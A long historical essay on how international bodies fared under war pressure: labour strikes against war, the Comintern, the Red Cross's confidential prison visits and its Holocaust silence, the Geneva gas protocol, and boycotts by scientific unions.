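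The case that a labour refusal worked is stronger for Sweden. Norway's parliament declared the union with Sweden over in June 1905, and some Swedish conservatives wanted to use force. Hjalmar Branting, who led the Swedish Social Democrats, told the king to keep his hands off Norway, and his party prepared for a general strike and resistance to a call-up. A young socialist, Zeth Höglund, went to prison for an anti-war manifesto.

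The Swedish government had other reasons to negotiate. The great powers wanted no war in Scandinavia, and Norwegians had voted for separation by 368,208 to 184. Norway also agreed to dismantle forts on the border. Historians generally treat the labour movement as one restraint among several, and its separate effect is hard to measure because nobody had to call the strike. The threat of a strike does seem to have made war less attractive to a government that was already reluctant.

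### The Jolly George and the Council of Action

In 1920 workers finally tried something close to Becker's proposal. Poland invaded Soviet Ukraine in late April and had taken Kiev by 8 May. The *Jolly George*, a ship at London's East India Dock, was waiting for cargo that included crates labelled as munitions for Poland. The main source for what followed is White's thesis *Anglo-Soviet Relations 1917-1924* (1972), which draws on Cabinet papers and union records.

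The dockers sent a deputation to their union, whose leaders included Ernest Bevin, and the union promised to support them if they refused to load or coal the ship. On 10 May they refused to load it. Come Here To Me's *When dockers and railwaymen said no* (2019) quotes Harry Pollitt, a communist who had been agitating in the docks for months, on how the crates came back onto the quay on 15 May, one with a small "Hands Off Russia!" sticker on its side. The ship sailed without the arms.

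Earlier that spring Pollitt had failed to stop work on two barges being converted to carry munitions to Poland, and on 1 May a Danish steamer, the *Neptune*, left the same dock despite his efforts. A named ship and a few men able to stop it were therefore not enough. By 10 May the capture of Kiev had made it hard to describe the arms as defensive, and the dockers had their union's support, which made them much less likely to lose their jobs.

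A passage quoted in the Marx Memorial Library's *British Labour Movement Responses to the Russian Revolution* credits the strike with having "completely changed the international situation". Kate Connelly, writing for a socialist website, sees in it an instinctive solidarity with Russian workers. White finds little sign of that effect or of that solidarity. In June the Labour Party's conference heavily defeated a motion to organise a general strike over Russia, and sent the prime minister another deputation instead.

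Labour's leaders changed their minds when British soldiers looked likely to be involved. By August the Red Army had driven the Poles back and was approaching Warsaw, and Britain had promised to protect Polish independence. On 9 August the Trades Union Congress, the Labour Party executive and Labour's MPs threatened to use "the whole industrial power of the organised workers" to prevent a war. They set up a Council of Action, and Bevin put its case to the prime minister, David Lloyd George, the next day. On 13 August more than a thousand delegates from unions and local Labour bodies authorised the Council to call any strike it thought necessary, and authorised the unions to collect a halfpenny per member to pay for it. About 350 local councils of action had formed by October.

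The government seems to have decided against sending troops before the Council made its threat. In January Lord Riddell, a newspaper proprietor, had noted in his diary that no nation would supply troops or money to fight the Bolsheviks. On 10 August 1920, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Lloyd George told the Commons that no Allied troops would go to Poland, as he had said before. He later compared the Council's threat to swinging a sledgehammer at an open door. White agrees that the Council did not change policy, since the government had never planned to send troops. *Polish Situation*, a newspaper report from that week, suggested that Lloyd George probably welcomed the threat because it gave him grounds for staying out.

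That seems right about troops, but in the same speech Lloyd George said that if peace talks failed because the Soviet terms were excessive, the Allies would equip the Polish army, send it military advisers, put economic pressure on Russia, and release stores to General Wrangel, who was fighting the Bolsheviks in the south. Herbert Asquith, the former prime minister, called these belligerent measures. The Council had promised to resist nearly all of them. The Poles routed the Red Army outside Warsaw in mid-August, so neither the government nor the Council had to carry out its threat. Nobody can know whether British railwaymen would have stopped a large programme of arms shipments that the Cabinet badly wanted.

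Besides making threats, the Council asked its local councils to report on the making and movement of munitions. The University of Warwick's archive guide *Form your Councils of Action!* describes the Council's list of shipments it suspected were going to Poland. This was monitoring, the second of the four powers, and workers were well placed to do it because they handled the goods. But the government refused passports to the two delegates the Council wanted to send to the peace talks, so they stayed at home.

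The Council's support was also limited. Basil Thomson, who reported to the Cabinet on revolutionary organisations, thought most people backed it because they feared conscription and had no great affection for Russia. By late November, with that fear gone, he expected a strike call to be a fiasco.

British workers also risked less by refusing than German or French workers had in 1914. No enemy was about to invade Britain, so they did not need Russian workers to strike at the same time. Poland bore the danger. On 16 August, with the Red Army close to Warsaw, the Polish Socialist Party appealed to British workers to support a small nation against what it called Soviet imperialism. The Council maintained that Polish independence was not really at risk, and it pressed Soviet negotiators to moderate their terms. Even so, it was asking Polish socialists to trust a government whose army was marching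 on their capital.

A labour refusal failed in Ireland, where the government cared more about the outcome. From May 1920 Irish dockers and railwaymen refused to move munitions and armed soldiers for the British forces fighting the independence movement. They hindered the army for months, but the railway companies dismissed more than a thousand men, the government threatened to let the railways close, and the strikers gave up in December. White notes that nobody seriously proposed reviving the Council of Action to help Ireland.

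### The Communist International

While British unions were debating the *Jolly George*, the Bolsheviks were rebuilding the International so that no party could back its own government's war, as parties had in 1914. Delegates to the second congress of the Communist International, or Comintern, met in Russia in July and August 1920. Giacomo Serrati, an Italian delegate, remarked that nobody had invented a "sincerometer" to test the parties that wanted to join. The congress adopted 21 conditions of admission, and Lenin drafted 19 of them.

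John Riddell's *The Comintern’s Twenty-One Conditions, 1920* (2022) gives the full text of the conditions, which address the Second International's weaknesses almost point by point. Decisions of the congress and its executive bound every party. Parties had to run on "iron discipline", control their own members of parliament, periodically purge their ranks, and expel anyone who rejected the conditions on principle. They also had to build a secret organisation alongside the legal one so they could keep working if their government banned them. On paper, the conditions supplied all four powers, including the last.

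Another condition required every party to give unconditional support to any soviet republic against counter-revolution, and to campaign against arms shipments to its enemies. Support for the revolution came to mean support for Soviet foreign policy, though in 1920 the condition may have looked like solidarity. The executive was based in Moscow, the Soviet state paid many of the bills, and the Soviet party was the only member that governed a great power. By the end of the decade Moscow was also choosing other parties' leaders. Squires (2026), in a thesis on British communists, describes the Comintern's decision to remove the British party's original leadership in 1929.

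Pollitt became the British party's general secretary that year and still held the post when Germany and the Soviet Union signed their non-aggression pact on 23 August 1939. For years the Comintern had told its parties to unite with others against fascism, so when war broke out Pollitt supported it and wrote a pamphlet called *How to Win the War*. French communist deputies voted for military credits on 2 September. Stalin then told Georgi Dimitrov, the Comintern's head, that this was a war between two groups of capitalist countries, and the parties received orders to oppose it. The British central committee complied in early October by 21 votes to 3. Pollitt voted against and lost his post. Many French communists left their party over the pact, but the party followed the new line and continued underground after the government banned it.

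The member parties followed the line, unlike the socialist parties in 1914. They did so again in June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union and they went back to supporting the war, and the British party restored Pollitt as leader. Both changes followed the needs of the Soviet government, and a member party could refuse them only by leaving.

The Comintern was a clear case of capture by one state. It could defy the governments of Britain and France but had no power against the Soviet government. Its rules made this hard to correct, because the discipline that kept member parties from giving in to their own governments also kept them from objecting to Moscow.

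In May 1943, when Stalin wanted to reassure his British and American allies, the Comintern's presidium proposed dissolving the organisation. The member parties agreed within weeks, without a congress. The last one had met in 1935, and the presidium said the war made another impossible.

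## How the Red Cross gains access by staying neutral

Unlike the Comintern, which could defy most governments because it obeyed one of them, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tries to stay acceptable to all governments. It asks armies and jailers to let its staff see the people they hold, and in return it does not publish most of what the staff find. No workers' International kept working across enemy lines during a world war, but the ICRC did so in both.

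### A committee of Swiss citizens

In 1859 Henry Dunant, a businessman from Geneva, found thousands of wounded men after the battle of Solferino in northern Italy, with hardly anyone to treat them. He wrote a book about it, and in 1863 he and four other Genevans formed a committee. The committee wanted volunteers in every country to prepare to help army doctors, and governments to agree that nobody should attack the wounded or the people caring for them. Twelve governments signed the first Geneva Convention in August 1864.

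The name "Red Cross" now covers several bodies. The ICRC works in wars and other violence. National Red Cross and Red Crescent societies in more than 190 countries mostly run services at home, such as ambulances and blood banks. Their international federation coordinates help after natural disasters.

The ICRC is legally a private association under Article 60 of the Swiss Civil Code, which also covers ordinary clubs. The *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025) provide for 15 to 25 members, who choose new members from among Swiss citizens and mostly work unpaid. Yet governments have written the committee's tasks into the Geneva Conventions, which almost every state has joined. It visits prisoners, traces missing people, receives complaints about breaches of the laws of war and prepares new law for governments to consider. Governments delegated this authority to the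 ICRC, though usually after it had already begun the work.

*Champions of Charity* (1996), by the historian John Hutchinson, argues that the national societies, by contrast, became auxiliaries of their own countries' armies. Governments wanted trained nurses and medical supplies under military command, and the societies wanted official standing. Florence Nightingale had objected from the start that such societies would take over duties that belonged to governments. In 1917 President Woodrow Wilson appointed a War Council, headed by the banker Henry Davison, to run the American Red Cross. After the war Davison founded a league of national societies, the forerunner of today's federation. Its first members were the societies of five victorious powers, and it initially excluded those of Germany and its allies.

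The worst case was the German Red Cross under Hitler. Its main leaders took part in the persecution and genocide, as François Bugnion, then a director of the ICRC, acknowledged in a 2002 address (Bugnion, in *Dialogue with the past*). In April 1942 the German Red Cross told the ICRC that it would give no information on "non-Aryan" detainees and asked the ICRC to stop enquiring, according to the ICRC's history of the period.

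The shared emblem therefore did not stop the societies from serving opposing governments, just as shared congresses had not stopped the socialist parties. Neutrality survived only in the small Geneva committee, helped by its all-Swiss membership. A board of French and German members would probably have split in August 1914. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The ICRC* still presents the Swiss-only rule as a guarantee of independence, but the rule also ties the committee to one government, which mattered a great deal in 1942.

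### What each side gives

When a war begins, the ICRC offers its services to every side. Its delegates ask to see all the prisoners and every part of the place where they are held, to talk to prisoners in private, to record their names, and to make repeat visits. They carry family messages and sometimes bring food or medicine. Afterwards they discuss what they found with the person in charge, and the ICRC sends a confidential report to the authorities.

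In wars between states, the 1949 Geneva Conventions oblige governments to admit ICRC delegates and let them interview detainees without witnesses. In civil wars, the ICRC can only offer to visit.

An army has its own reasons to let the Red Cross visit its prisoners. The enemy usually holds some of the army's soldiers and may treat them worse if it hears of abuses. A list of prisoners' names gives families news they would otherwise demand from the war ministry. The army can also expect the visitors not to talk to the press or testify in court.

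The emblem depends on a similar bargain. A red cross on a white ground marks medical staff, hospitals and vehicles that soldiers must not attack. It protects them only while soldiers believe that those who display it are not fighting or spying. If one side moves ammunition in ambulances, soldiers may stop trusting the emblem and attack other ambulances too.

The ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) sets out how it responds to violations. Delegates first raise a violation privately with those responsible, going to a higher level if necessary. If that fails, the ICRC may discreetly ask another government with influence over the offender to intervene. It may then say publicly that its talks are going badly, without describing the abuses in detail.

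The ICRC publicly condemns violations only as a last resort, when four conditions are met. The violations must be major and repeated, or likely to be repeated. Delegates must have seen them, or have reliable and verifiable sources. Confidential efforts must have failed. And publicity must be in the interest of the people affected. The last condition is the hardest to judge, because the ICRC can almost always argue that speaking out would make it lose access to other victims.

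The ICRC also refuses to testify about specific violations. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* page explains that armies would see it as taking sides if its reports appeared in court. The International Criminal Court and several other tribunals recognise its right to withhold confidential information, a privilege that the ICRC says no other organisation has.

### The prisoner agency and the visits

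In August 1914 the ICRC had about ten members and no treaty mandate to protect prisoners of war. In 1912 a Red Cross conference had asked it to prepare to help prisoners, and it had fifty years of good relations with governments. While the Socialist Bureau was giving up on its Paris congress, the ICRC set up an International Prisoners-of-War Agency in Geneva.

According to the ICRC (2005), the warring governments sent the Agency lists of the men they had captured, and staff made out a card for each prisoner. They filed the cards by nationality, together with enquiries from families, and wrote to the family when a card matched an enquiry. Another index grouped missing men by regiment and company so the Agency could question their captured comrades. One French prisoner in Turkey, for example, reported that a missing man, Arthur Doucet, had died at sea.

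The ICRC's International Prisoners-of-War Agency received about 5,000 requests a day, and by the end of 1914 some 1,200 people worked for it, most of them women, according to Swissinfo's *How the ICRC stood by First World War prisoners* (2014). It sent out more than 1.8 million parcels and consignments of relief. Counts of its cards range from 4.8 million to seven million. The ICRC's *The International Prisoners-of-War Agency* (2007) gives six million and says the cards made it possible to trace two million prisoners. It also reports that delegates visited 524 camps.

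Armies captured about seven million men in that war, so the Agency's files covered roughly a third of them. Italy and Austria-Hungary exchanged their lists directly, and the Danish Red Cross dealt with prisoners on the Russian front. Governments used the Agency because it was convenient and could do without it when they had another channel.

The ICRC's authority was entrepreneurial at first, since no government had to send its prisoner lists to Geneva. Governments later delegated authority to it. Their 1929 convention on prisoners of war provided for a central information agency that the ICRC could propose, and the 1949 Conventions gave ICRC delegates the right to visit prisoners.

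The system grew much larger in the Second World War. *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)* (Farré, 2012) reports that the ICRC had about 3,400 staff and volunteers by the end of 1944. Its delegates made about 12,750 visits to prisoner-of-war camps during the war. The American Red Cross alone sent over 200,000 tonnes of goods for Allied prisoners. Ships paid for by London or Washington but flying the ICRC's flag carried the parcels to Lisbon, and sealed trains took them from Switzerland to the camps. Farré compares the ICRC to an international postman for prisoners of war.

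Germany accepted this service for British and American prisoners while Britain and the United States held Germans, but it refused to apply the 1929 convention to Soviet prisoners, using the excuse that the Soviet Union had not joined it. More than three million of them died. German policy killed these men, and ICRC visits alone would not have saved them, but the contrast shows how much the exchange depended on both sides wanting it.

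In later wars the ICRC also visited many people whom governments held as rebels or security suspects. Its delegates visited Robben Island, South Africa's prison for opponents of apartheid, from 1964. In 2005 they saw more than half a million detainees in about 76 countries. A visit does not by itself improve a prison, and it is hard to separate the effect of the ICRC's private complaints from other pressure.

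Two leaks show that confidentiality can protect the ICRC's access to detainees but can also keep abuse out of public view. In January 1960 *Le Monde* published much of an ICRC report on French detention camps in Algeria, including evidence of torture, and France suspended the visits for about a year. In October 2003 delegates visited Abu Ghraib, the American prison in Iraq, and saw guards keeping men naked in dark cells. They broke off the visit and complained to the officers in charge, but the abuse continued. It became a scandal only when photographs appeared the following April, and the ICRC's report leaked soon afterwards.

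Critics could fairly say that the photographs achieved what the confidential complaints had not. The ICRC argued that it had told the people who could stop the abuse, and that publishing would have risked its access to other American prisons, including Guantánamo Bay. But those officials had ignored a well-founded warning, and the public learned of it only through a leak.

### The appeal the ICRC did not make

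Bugnion says the ICRC's leaders knew about the genocide of the Jews by the summer of 1942. That November, Carl Burckhardt, a leading member, confirmed to an American consul that Hitler had ordered Germany made "free of Jews". He added that there was nowhere to resettle them, implying that the order could only mean killing them.

By then the ICRC had drafted a public appeal about the bombing of civilians, the tightening blockade, the deportation and massacre of civilians, and prisoners whom the 1929 convention did not protect. On 14 October 1942 the committee met in full session and decided not to issue it.

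Some members feared that the appeal would endanger the ICRC's work with prisoners of war. Even those who most wanted the appeal conceded that it would change nothing. Philip Etter, a member of both the committee and the Swiss government, spoke against it, as the government wished. Some members did not want to embarrass Switzerland, which was surrounded by Germany and its allies.

The committee had also continued its private diplomacy. On 24 September it had proposed to Germany that each side treat its foreign detainees like civilian internees, who could receive letters and parcels. The proposal failed, though in January 1943 Germany allowed a small parcel programme for some foreign prisoners in the concentration camps.

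Jacques Moreillon, a senior ICRC official, later said he did not believe an appeal would have helped the Jews, according to the news agency JTA. He was probably right about Germany itself, since the extermination of the Jews continued after the Allied governments publicly condemned it on 17 December 1942.

The fear for prisoners of war is harder to assess. The week of the meeting, Germany and Britain were shackling each other's prisoners in reprisal, so relations over prisoners were already fragile. But Britain held German soldiers, which gave Germany a reason to keep admitting delegates whatever the ICRC said, so the committee may have overestimated how much its access depended on silence.

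The ICRC opened its archives to the historian Jean-Claude Favez, who concluded in 1988 that it should have spoken out. He also asked why it had tried nothing between sending parcels and making a public appeal, such as a letter to Hitler or a mission to Berlin by Burckhardt or the ICRC's president, Max Huber. Bugnion agrees with this criticism and faults the ICRC more for its timid private approaches than for its public silence. I think he is right, because the usual defence of confidentiality assumes that someone is pressing hard in private.

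Pressure was more likely to work on Germany's allies. In July 1944 Huber wrote to Hungary's ruler, Miklós Horthy, as did other foreign leaders, and Horthy halted the deportations. By then Germany and the Hungarian authorities had deported more than 400,000 Jews, and Horthy could see that Germany was losing. ICRC delegates in Hungary, Slovakia and Romania also protected some people, which suggests that earlier and stronger action there might have saved more.

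Access could also give a false picture. In June 1944 an ICRC delegate, Maurice Rossel, visited the Theresienstadt ghetto, which the Germans had prepared for the occasion, and Nazi propagandists used his visit. Monitors need to see a place as it normally is, and one announced visit could not ensure that.

In 1995, Cornelio Sommaruga became the first ICRC president to publicly acknowledge the organization's silence about the Holocaust as a moral failure. Peter Maurer, president from 2012 to 2022, went further in a speech in Geneva (Maurer 2015, in *Remembering the Shoah*). He said the ICRC had treated Nazi Germany as a "regular partner" that sometimes broke the law, and had applied its standard procedures to something wholly different. This shows a limit of neutrality. An intermediary between two armies can assume that both have some interest in restraint because each holds the other's prisoners,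 but the Jews of Europe had no army holding German prisoners.

### Biafra and the doctors who wanted to speak

The argument came up again in Nigeria, where the eastern region of Biafra tried to secede in 1967. The federal government blockaded it, and television across Europe showed starving children. Bernard Kouchner, a French doctor who worked there for the Red Cross, accused the ICRC of staying silent during a genocide, as it had in the 1940s. In December 1971, he and other doctors who had served in Biafra joined a group around the medical journal *Tonus* to found Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

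Farré explains that the "without borders" movement used the ICRC's wartime silence to justify a new kind of humanitarian action, in which doctors spoke publicly about what they saw. Desgrandchamps, a historian of the Biafran war, points out in a discussion with Micheletti and David that this story is partly legend. The French doctors in Biafra were fairly lenient towards the ICRC, and MSF's first charter required its members to keep their opinions to themselves.

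The charge of genocide was also doubtful. Rony Brauman, a former president of MSF, calls it fabricated (Brauman (2004), in *Biafra*). Biafra's leaders had an interest in the claim because it won them sympathy and relief. The mass killing that many people feared did not follow their defeat in 1970. If the ICRC had endorsed the accusation, it would have supported one side's propaganda.

But the ICRC's silence did not secure its access. In June 1969 a Nigerian fighter shot down a Red Cross relief plane, killing the crew, and later that month the government took the coordination of relief away from the ICRC. Nigerian officials believed that the flights helped Biafra hold out, and the ICRC's discretion did not change their minds.

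Speaking out has drawbacks too. Ethiopia expelled MSF's French section in 1985 after it protested that the government was using famine relief to force people to resettle. The ICRC now says public campaigning complements its own approach. This seems sensible when others have seen enough to speak out, but in a closed prison the ICRC's delegates may be the only outside witnesses.

### From the gas appeal to the Geneva Protocol

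In 1918 the ICRC tried something different and asked both sides to give up poison gas. Germany had begun large-scale chlorine attacks in April 1915 and introduced mustard gas in July 1917. The committee launched its appeal on 6 February and sent it two days later to heads of state, national societies, religious leaders and the press.

The full text, in the ICRC's *World War I* (1918), contains an early description of an arms race. An army facing gas must use it too in order to survive, and must then try to outdo the enemy, so each side invents ever deadlier poisons. The committee therefore proposed that the armies immediately sign an agreement under the Red Cross flag. As with the two parties and the general strike, neither side could safely act alone.

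President Raymond Poincaré of France told the ICRC's representatives in March that the Allies would stop using gas if their enemies did. The Allies sent a formal reply in May that supported an agreement and blamed Germany for gas warfare. Germany did not reply until 12 September, two months before the war ended. Its reply blamed the Allies, and both sides kept using gas.

The ICRC calls the appeal a partial success and says its work contributed directly to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. But The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* says the appeal backfired because both sides questioned the ICRC's motives. The timing may have encouraged suspicion, since Germany had mustard gas and the Allies were still developing theirs.

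In Zanders's (2025) detailed account of the drafting, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the decisive proposals come from governments. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the experts thought only a ban on gas attacks on cities was practical. The American delegation overruled them and obtained a full ban on the use of gas, but France would not ratify the treaty because of its submarine rules, and it never came into force.

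The next opportunity came in May 1925, when a conference on the arms trade opened in Geneva. The United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them defenceless against those that had one. Delegates also could not find a good way to distinguish war gases from industrial chemicals. General de Marinis of Italy argued that a ban on use mattered more than a ban on trade.

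A Swiss delegate then pressed the conference to condemn gas rather than leave the matter to a later meeting, and the Americans offered their Washington text as a basis. Poland's General Sosnkowski insisted on adding germ warfare, which the drafters had left out. Delegates signed the Protocol on 17 June.

The ICRC helped keep the subject in public view, and governments cited public opinion when they acted. Showing that the ICRC had much more influence than this would take better evidence, since the wording came largely from treaties that governments had already negotiated. The 1918 appeal asked for a ban, but only governments could make it law.

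The Protocol was also narrow. It banned using the weapons but let countries make and store them. A party could retaliate if attacked, and the ban did not apply against an enemy that had not joined. There were no inspections. Even so, 146 states are now parties, and most lawyers think the ban binds everyone. Governments later extended it to possession, with conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

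The first serious test came when Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol. ICRC delegates saw the victims' burns. The ICRC had publicly called for a ban on poison gas, but when the League of Nations asked it for information, it declined on grounds of neutrality. In July 1936 its president told colleagues that they had kept silent because they did not know the truth, which was hard to reconcile with the delegates' reports.

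The ICRC did better in 1967, when its doctors found signs of poison gas while treating wounded people in Yemen's civil war. It sent their reports to all the authorities concerned, asked for a solemn promise not to use gas, and issued a press release. It has since argued publicly for limits on other weapons, including landmines and autonomous weapons.

### Money and the missing penalty

Governments supply more than four-fifths of the ICRC's budget, and they are often the ones it has to criticise. The United States has long been the largest donor, and Switzerland is another large one. The ICRC cannot tax anybody or charge its users, and its Statutes list contributions from governments and national societies as its main resources.

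The finances of the International Committee of the Red Cross have deteriorated. In 2023 it announced cuts of about 430 million Swiss francs and some 1,800 jobs. In November 2025 it said that it would cut its 2026 budget by 17 per cent, to 1.8 billion francs, and shed a further 2,900 jobs. These cuts limit its work even if donors have no political motive, because fewer delegates make fewer visits.

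The ICRC's closeness to Switzerland still worries some former ICRC staff. In *The Contemporary ICRC and Its Critics*, Forsythe (2024) describes a group of about 45 former officials who feared that the organization was losing its independence. They objected when Maurer, a former Swiss diplomat, joined the board of the World Economic Forum while he was president of the ICRC. Maurer replied that the Forum gave him access to influential people. Defenders in Geneva considered the dispute overblown. Forsythe finds that the critics raised important points, but he does not endorse all of them. Switzerland has formally guaranteed the ICRC's independence, but warring parties may still doubt it.

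The ICRC clearly has the second of the four powers, because its delegates see whether armies keep the rules in places that journalists and judges cannot enter. It has less of the first, because it prepares new law but governments adopt it. It has almost none of the third. It can withdraw or condemn in public, but it cannot fine or arrest anyone, and its delegates do not testify in the courts that can.

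The ICRC has endured, but governments can still deny it access. After October 2023, Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees, and Hamas did not let the ICRC visit the hostages in Gaza. The ICRC could not force either to grant access.

The ICRC gives up much of its ability to punish so that armies will let its delegates in to observe. More money would not remove this tradeoff, because an army would still have a strong reason to keep delegates out if it expected their notes to reach a prosecutor.

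## What scientific unions kept and lost when their countries fought

Scientific unions can shut people out, which the Red Cross avoids doing. A scientific union is a federation of national academies or research councils in one field, and it mostly controls recognition. The chemists' union, IUPAC, settles the names of new elements. The astronomers' union decided in 2006 that Pluto no longer counted as a planet. The International Mathematical Union (IMU) awards the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, at the congress it holds every four years. Some unions also publish journals, though publishers and national societies own most journals.

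Scientists' careers depend on recognition, so a union has some of the third power, the ability to penalize people who break a rule. But it has that power only over people who care what other scientists think of them, and only while its national members cooperate. In 1994 IUPAC proposed names for elements 104 to 109, after American and Soviet laboratories had argued for decades over who made several of them first. It rejected "seaborgium", the Americans' choice for element 106, because it had ruled out naming elements after living people. The American Chemical Society kept using the name, and in 1997 IUPAC accepted it.

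### The academies in 1914

European and American academies formed the International Association of Academies in 1899. They took turns running it, and the Berlin academy was in charge when the First World War began. Their projects included a complete edition of Leibniz's works, which French and German scholars were preparing together.

On 4 October 1914, 93 German scholars, scientists and artists published an appeal "to the civilised world", now usually called the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three. They denied that Germany had caused the war or wronged Belgium by invading it, and that German troops had behaved brutally in Leuven, where soldiers had burned the university library. They also defended German militarism as the protector of German culture. The signatories included the physicists Max Planck and Wilhelm Röntgen and the chemist Fritz Haber, who later ran Germany's gas warfare.

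More than a hundred British scholars published a reply in *The Times* that month. The French Academy of Sciences expelled signatories of the manifesto of the 93 in 1915. In Berlin the physiologist Georg Friedrich Nicolai wrote a counter-appeal for European unity and found three people to sign it with him. One was Albert Einstein. Another, the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster, had already signed the manifesto.

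Some signatories later said they had never read the text. Planck qualified his support in an open letter in 1916, and when the *New York Times* asked the 76 surviving signatories in 1921, 60 expressed some regret. The signatories would have risked far less by keeping quiet in 1914 than the socialist leaders would have by resisting, so fear of repression explains little here. Most seem to have believed what their government told them.

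The neutral Dutch academy was supposed to run the Association until the war ended, but the plan failed and the Association never recovered. The Berlin academy eventually began publishing Leibniz's works by itself.

### Shutting out the Central Powers

Allied scientists met in London in October 1918 and agreed not to resume relations with their German colleagues as before. In Brussels the following July, they set up the International Research Council, which had separate unions for astronomy, chemistry and other fields. Its rules admitted the Allied countries and, by vote, neutral ones. They barred Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria from the council, and those countries' national scientific bodies from every union.

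The Council's president, the French mathematician Émile Picard, and his allies had an argument for the penalty, since German scientists had publicly defended the invasion of Belgium and some had helped to make poison gas. But the penalty fell on whole countries, so it punished Germans who had opposed the war along with those who had signed the manifesto. It also bound only the Council's members, and in 1919 the Swedish academy awarded Haber the Nobel Prize in chemistry.

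Dutch and other neutral scientists pressed the Council to admit the excluded countries. In 1925 they won a majority but not the two-thirds they needed. The Council dropped the ban only in June 1926, after Germany had signed the Locarno treaties with France and Belgium and shortly before it joined the League of Nations. German academies then declined the invitation because they had come to see the Council as an instrument of the victors.

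Mathematicians lost their union over the boycott of Germans. The first International Mathematical Union (IMU), founded in 1920, kept Germans out of the congresses of 1920 and 1924. Salvatore Pincherle, the Italian organiser of the 1928 congress in Bologna, invited them despite the union's objections, and David Hilbert led a large German delegation there. The quarrel left the union without a purpose, and mathematicians let it lapse in 1932. They founded the present IMU after the Second World War.

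Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) provide the best measurement of this loss in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*. They first checked that the flow of knowledge between countries had shrunk. After 1914, scientists cited recent research from abroad less often, and the titles of papers from different countries became less alike.

To separate the loss of foreign knowledge from the war's other effects on laboratories, such as the loss of staff and money, they compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with scientists who had relied on leading research from home. The war disrupted both groups but cut only the first off from its main sources. After 1914, that group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

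Among scientists who lost access to research, productivity fell twice as much for those who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. The most prolific scientists had the largest absolute declines.

These figures cover the war and the boycott together, so they do not show how much of the damage Picard's Council caused. They do show that breaking off scientific contact does considerable harm, including to the countries that impose the break when their own scientists had been learning from the other side. The German academies never apologised for the manifesto, so it is hard to say what the boycott achieved.

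### Free participation and its tests

The International Council of Scientific Unions replaced the Research Council in 1931 and later adopted nearly the opposite rule. From 1958 it formally committed itself to political non-discrimination, meaning that any genuine scientist should be able to take part, whatever their country's government did. In 1963 it set up a committee to defend the free circulation of scientists.

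East Germany was one reason for the committee. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, NATO governments used their control of travel papers to keep most East German scientists out. The Council could not issue visas, but it could urge unions to hold congresses only in countries that would admit everyone. This gave the Council some leverage, because governments like hosting congresses. But the travel restrictions outlasted the 1960s and ended only as relations between the two Germanys improved.

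China's participation was harder to settle. Beijing withdrew from the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a large programme of joint observation, because Taiwan was taking part. It joined the Council only in 1982, under an arrangement that let scientific bodies from both Beijing and Taipei belong.

The International Mathematical Union's control over its prizes gave it little power over governments. It awarded Grigory Margulis a Fields Medal in 1978, but the Soviet authorities did not let him travel to Helsinki to collect it.

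Many scientists thought free participation was too soft on such governments. When the Soviet government exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to Gorky in 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars for six months, and thousands of American scientists pledged to stop cooperating. The boycott kept public attention on Sakharov, but it probably did not bring about his return in December 1986, which came after Mikhail Gorbachev had decided to loosen Soviet politics in general.

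### Russian scientists after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, scientific unions faced the same choice again, and this time most tried to treat individual scientists separately from their institutions. Two days after the invasion, the IMU moved its 2022 congress from St Petersburg to an online format. It later held the prize ceremony in Helsinki, where Maryna Viazovska, a Ukrainian, received a Fields Medal. The IMU did not expel Russia, and Russian mathematicians could still take part. The International Science Council, successor to the Council of Scientific Unions, condemned the invasion and warned against isolating whole scientific communities.

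Laboratories went further, often because governments control them. Germany's main research organisations froze official cooperation with Russia within days. The member states of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and ended the cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024, which affected about 500 scientists. CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre in Dubna, near Moscow.

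Credit was one of the hardest questions. For about a year, CERN's large experiments delayed final publication of their papers because their members could not agree on whether to name Russian institutes. They settled on listing the Russian authors without their employers, so only the individuals received credit.

An article in Social Science Space (2022), by a scholar of international research collaboration, accepted that democracies had to respond to the invasion but warned that cutting research ties slows work on global problems and makes later cooperation harder. It also reported that cooperation between the West and China was already breaking down in microelectronics and quantum computing because of security fears on both sides. In strategic fields like these, governments tend to decide who may work with whom before scientific unions meet to discuss it.

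### Pugwash and the test ban

Scientists have also tried to bring rival governments closer by talking privately. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine other scholars called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born businessman, paid for the meeting. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project, ran the meetings that followed. Participants came as individuals, talked without the press, and then told their governments what they had learned.

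This worked because some participants had influence with their governments. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference of 1960 and weeks later became President Kennedy's science adviser.

The usual evidence for Pugwash's influence is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. Negotiations had stalled over underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, which the Soviet Union called spying. At Pugwash's London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed resolving the dispute with sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". In December, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

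The idea's path from a private meeting to a head of government's letter is impressive, but the negotiation it served failed. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, the two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed did not ban underground testing. The treaty needed no black boxes because each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory.

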